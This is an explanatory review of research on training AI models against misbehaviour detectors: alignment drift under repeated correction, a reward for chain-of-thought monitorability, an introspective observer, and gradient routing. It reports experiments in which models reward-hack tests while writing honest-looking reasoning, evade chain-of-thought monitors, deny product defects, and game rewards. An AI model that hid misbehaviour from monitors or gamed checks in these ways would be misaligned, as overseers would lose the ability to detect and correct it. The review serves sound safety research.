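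A company that can't afford to discard a model will be tempted to adjust the training and try again until the model passes. The detector then influences training, though far more weakly than a gradient does. MacDermott notes that developers of ordinary machine learning systems do this all the time and that overfitting to the check is much less of a problem there. The approach also needs a reliable detector to keep out of training, and Nanda says there is no lie detector he trusts.

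Goodfire suggests using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. Goodfire acknowledges that different tools can still share a weakness, as the language-model judges did in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could usefully train a model against one detector and measure how well each of several others catches the misbehaviour that remains.

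### What repeated correction leaves behind

Developers update a model many times, and any update may introduce misalignment that their detector misses. The Alignment Drift Hypothesis (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) holds that an aligned system will generally drift into misalignment after enough changes, even if developers keep correcting it with a fixed, unreliable detector.

For example, suppose that in each round of updates, 10% of the aligned models among the 1,000 become misaligned. The detector catches 90% of these, and the developers restore them to alignment. The rest stay misaligned.

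| Round | Models the detector flags | Hidden misaligned models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 | 82 | 96 |
| 50 | 55 | 395 |
| 100 | 33 | 634 |

Alarms fall by almost two thirds, so a developer who watches only the alarms would think things were improving. No model has tried to evade the detector, which still catches 90% of new cases.

The table assumes that hidden misalignment never goes away. Clymer and colleagues point out that if random changes disturb alignment because it is a very specific state, they should also disturb hidden misalignment, which is specific too. If 10% of the hidden models change in a way that the detector catches in each round, their number levels off at about 90 instead of rising towards 1,000. For the hypothesis to hold, hidden misalignment must be more stable than alignment. Clymer and colleagues suggest that it might be, since more goals may be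 compatible with appearing aligned than with being aligned, but they know of no test of this.

Models may also differ in how easily they drift. In a simulation of 10,000 agents, Clymer and colleagues found that the aligned share fell only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because the agents that drifted easily did so early, leaving the stable ones. When fewer agents were very stable at the start, misalignment built up much faster.

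The second simulation by Clymer and colleagues uses gradient descent and lets the detector become biased. In a simplified version, the detector's reading is alignment + bias, with a maximum of 1. A chance disturbance lowers alignment from 1 to 0.8. Because alignment and bias affect the reading equally, gradient descent raises each by 0.1, which brings the reading back to 1 but alignment only to 0.9. After five such disturbances, alignment is 0.5, bias is 0.5, and the reading is still 1. In their simulation, a large enough penalty for bias kept the model aligned. The penalty represents the capability a model might lose by distorting the features that the detector reads.

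Experiments on real models were inconclusive. Llama-70B hardly drifted during fine-tuning, while GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. The arithmetic is still a good reason not to treat a drop in alarms as evidence of alignment, and to replace or improve a detector that has guided many rounds of correction.

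### Reasoning that predicts the output

Unlike discarding models or improving detectors, other methods make the model itself easier to read. They work much like the white lines in the robot's scene, which gave human raters a new visual cue.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a model when its CoT helps to predict its output. They use *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the CoT reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. With x for the prompt, z for the CoT and y for the output, it is

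I(Y; Z | X) = average of ln [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)]

The second probability is hard to compute, because it covers every CoT the model might have written. But GRPO already samples a group of n attempts at each prompt, so the average over those CoTs can stand in for it. The reward for attempt i is

reward = [ln p(yᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln ((1/n) × sum over k of p(yᵢ | x, zₖ))] ÷ length of yᵢ

Suppose there are two attempts, and the first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.2 after the other attempt's CoT. The average is 0.5, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. Suppose instead that both CoTs describe an honest general solution, but the first output is a program that just returns the expected test results. That program is equally likely after either CoT, so the reward is zero even if nobody labels the program as a hack.

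In the first experiments, the model also received one reward for the task and another for satisfying a CoT monitor. The tasks were programming, solving maths problems, and translating theorems into the formal language Lean. Any negative answer passed on the maths task, and an empty statement passed on the Lean task. With only the task and monitor rewards, the models learned to hack while their CoTs looked honest. Adding the information reward made the programming model unlearn its hacks and kept the maths model from learning any. It reduced hacking on the Lean task but did not stop it.

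A second paper from the same group, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, applies the reward in a separate stage after other training, without any monitor or task reward, and makes two changes. First, the most informative quarter of CoTs all get the same reward, so the pressure falls on the others. Second, an added term limits how far the outputs that follow a given CoT may move from the original model's, because a model could otherwise raise its reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning. The information reward acts only on the CoT's tokens and the limit only on the output's, a separation much like that in reward targeting.

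Anwar and colleagues tested this on three models whose chains of thought had already become less useful. One was GPT-OSS-120B after 200 steps of training to keep its reasoning short. On GPQA-Diamond, the new stage recovered 56% of the drop in the model's legibility and coverage ratings and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On maths competition problems, it recovered only 24% of the drop in ratings.

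The other two models had learned to hide misbehaviour. One was the Qwen model that evaded a CoT monitor while cheating on programming tests. The second was a customer-support model that had been given invented documents about concealing product defects and about a monitor that would cause it to be shut down. The last row of the table shows the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share that the monitor missed.

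| | Coding model, before → after | Support model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked the tests, or denied a defect | 86.3% → 26.6% | 55.6% → 24.5% |
| Share of these cases the monitor caught | 1.4% → 37.4% | 39.5% → 93.1% |
| Undetected misbehaviour | 85% → 17% | 34% → 2% |

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the coding result, because a reward for length alone produced CoTs of about the same length, and the monitor caught only 3.9% of the hacks in that case. Much of the improvement, however, came from a change in behaviour. The coding model began to write different CoTs that it would have followed with correct code even before training. Developers would welcome this change, but the method did less to expose the remaining hacks, and the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of them.

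The reward doesn't distinguish information about misbehaviour, which a monitor needs, from other information about the output. Anwar and colleagues prove that a CoT must be informative about the output to help a monitor, but that this isn't enough. The average also includes the output's own CoT, so with 16 attempts the reward before dividing by length can't exceed ln 16, or about 2.8. If the 16 programs differ in their variable names, a CoT that mentions only those names might get close to this maximum without revealing that the program cheats.

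Models can also try to exploit the reward. When the prompt told GPT-OSS-120B how the reward worked and how to game it, the share of CoTs that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 26%. A vaguer hint raised it to 55%. Anwar and colleagues consider such gaming rare because a judge found an explicit attempt in only about 1% of cases. The rise in copying suggests that a more capable model might game the reward more effectively. In the second paper, however, the monitors did about as well after the researchers removed copied answers.

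The method requires extra computing power, since scoring every output after every CoT takes 256 evaluations for a group of 16. The coding model's CoTs also grew from 53 tokens to 237. Extending the method to agents would be harder, because an agent's task has many steps, each with its own possible continuations. Anwar and colleagues haven't tested whether the gains persist after further training or in a model that tries to evade monitoring.

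### An observer with the assistant's weights

A developer could also ask the model what it did. Ordinary training does little to reward accurate answers, and a model that has falsely claimed to have run some code may repeat the claim when a user asks. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a separate role, the *observer*, which shares the assistant's weights and activations, reads the conversation, and answers questions about the assistant. Its answers never enter the assistant's context.

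The training data come from the assistant's actual behaviour. For one set of questions, the researchers sampled five of the assistant's answers to a prompt and had another model write questions about them, which the observer had to answer from the prompt alone. For another set, they secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to infer the trait from the reply. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, the observer predicted how the assistant's behaviour would change after an edit to the prompt, and received more reward for a smaller squared error. For example, if the observer gives a probability of 0.7 and the assistant shows the behaviour in 90% of samples, the squared error is 0.04. Throughout, a second training signal kept the assistant close to its original behaviour.

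The researchers built the observer from Qwen3.6-27B and tested it on kinds of misbehaviour it had not been trained on, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Asking the assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| A model trained to answer questions about the activations | 0.796 |
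| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the observer's data, but without the assistant's weights, reached only 0.684 and 0.647. The paper cites this as evidence that access to the assistant's own computation helps. It probably does, but an outside model with no such training did much better than these two, so something else may have lowered their scores. The observer's lead also disappeared when the methods reasoned before answering, with the observer scoring 0.823 and an outside model 0.822.

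This is a practical version of the reporter that Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined for the diamond in the vault, and it has a similar problem. The labels describe behaviour that another model could see in the samples, so an observer that translates the assistant's internal state would receive the same reward as one that only predicts its visible behaviour. The paper leaves open which one the observer learned. If the assistant had a goal that never showed in any sample, no training question would test for it.

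Training the observer also changed the assistant. Asking the new assistant directly gave an AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776, and every other method improved on average too. This spillover was helpful, but it shows that the two roles are connected, so training the assistant could damage the observer. The paper therefore advises developers not to reward the assistant according to the observer's reports, which means they again have to choose between training on a detector and keeping it out of training.

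Developers would probably have to keep training the observer as the assistant changes, which adds to the cost. The evidence comes from a single model that wrote no reasoning in the tests, and the reward-hacking test had only 40 examples. The paper doesn't compare the observer with a monitor that reads a chain of thought, so developers can't learn from it whether the observer would find anything that such a monitor misses.

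### Confining an update to chosen parameters

Gradient routing restricts which parts of a network each training example can update, rather than adding something to observe. In *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), the network computes its output as usual, but a mask for each example blocks part of the gradient during backpropagation. A developer can confine everything the network learns from unwanted examples to one part and delete that part after training.

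The labels don't have to cover every unwanted example. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues restricted the training updates from the word "California" to one chosen number in a language model's activations. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not restricted the updates from those words. They use the term *absorption* for this tendency of a part of the network that specialises in some examples to learn related ones as well.

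Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use this effect against reward hacking. They add two sets of new neurons to a model, called "retain" and "forget". When a monitor flags an attempt at a task, only the forget neurons learn from it, with an update twice as strong as usual. Both sets learn from all other attempts. After training, they delete the forget neurons.

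In one toy task, a small model answers questions such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns 1, and each use of "actually" or "indeed" mistakenly earns another 0.1, but the monitor flags only "actually". If developers subtract 0.5 for a flagged word, "actually yellow" earns 0.6 and "indeed yellow" still earns 1.1, so the model learns to use "indeed". With routing, both answers earn 1.1, so the model gains nothing by switching to "indeed".

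The main test used Qwen3-8B on a version of Countdown in which the model wrote both its solution and the program that tested it. The monitor recognised only one hack, replacing the test with one that always passes. When Ward and colleagues penalised that hack, the model stopped using it but removed a rule from the test in about 26% of attempts, so a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With routing, the model used the recognisable hack in up to 38% of attempts during training, but hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero after the researchers deleted the forget neurons. On a version of the task where hacking was impossible, the model's solve rate after the deletion was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both sets of neurons learned from every attempt, deleting the forget neurons still left hacking at about 22%, so the drop to nearly zero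 depended on the routing.

This is good evidence that routing avoids the incentive to evade a monitor, but weaker evidence that deletion removes hacks the monitor can't see, because those hacks never became common in this test. The six toy tasks test this more directly, since without intervention the banana model learned to use both words. Routing suppressed the undetected hacks there too. But in those tasks Ward and colleagues also ran the model without its forget neurons during training and penalised any hacks the monitor flagged, which brings back some of the incentive that routing is meant to avoid.

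The method also needs a related task with no way to cheat. Otherwise, training never directly improves the version of the model that developers will release, which has to work without the forget neurons. In the Countdown test, the related task was a set of ordinary programming problems. For a complicated real task, developers may not know how to build a related task, since they would have to be sure it had no exploitable flaw.

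Routing might also help build the design that separates beliefs from desires. A detector's reward could update only the parameters that hold a model's desires and leave alone the representations the detector reads. Nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters or could acquire them without becoming less capable.

Hacks the monitor misses still matter, because both sets of neurons learn from every attempt it doesn't flag. If an unflagged hack resembles a flagged one, the forget neurons may absorb it. If it has little in common with any flagged hack, the retain neurons can learn it too, and it remains after the forget neurons are deleted.
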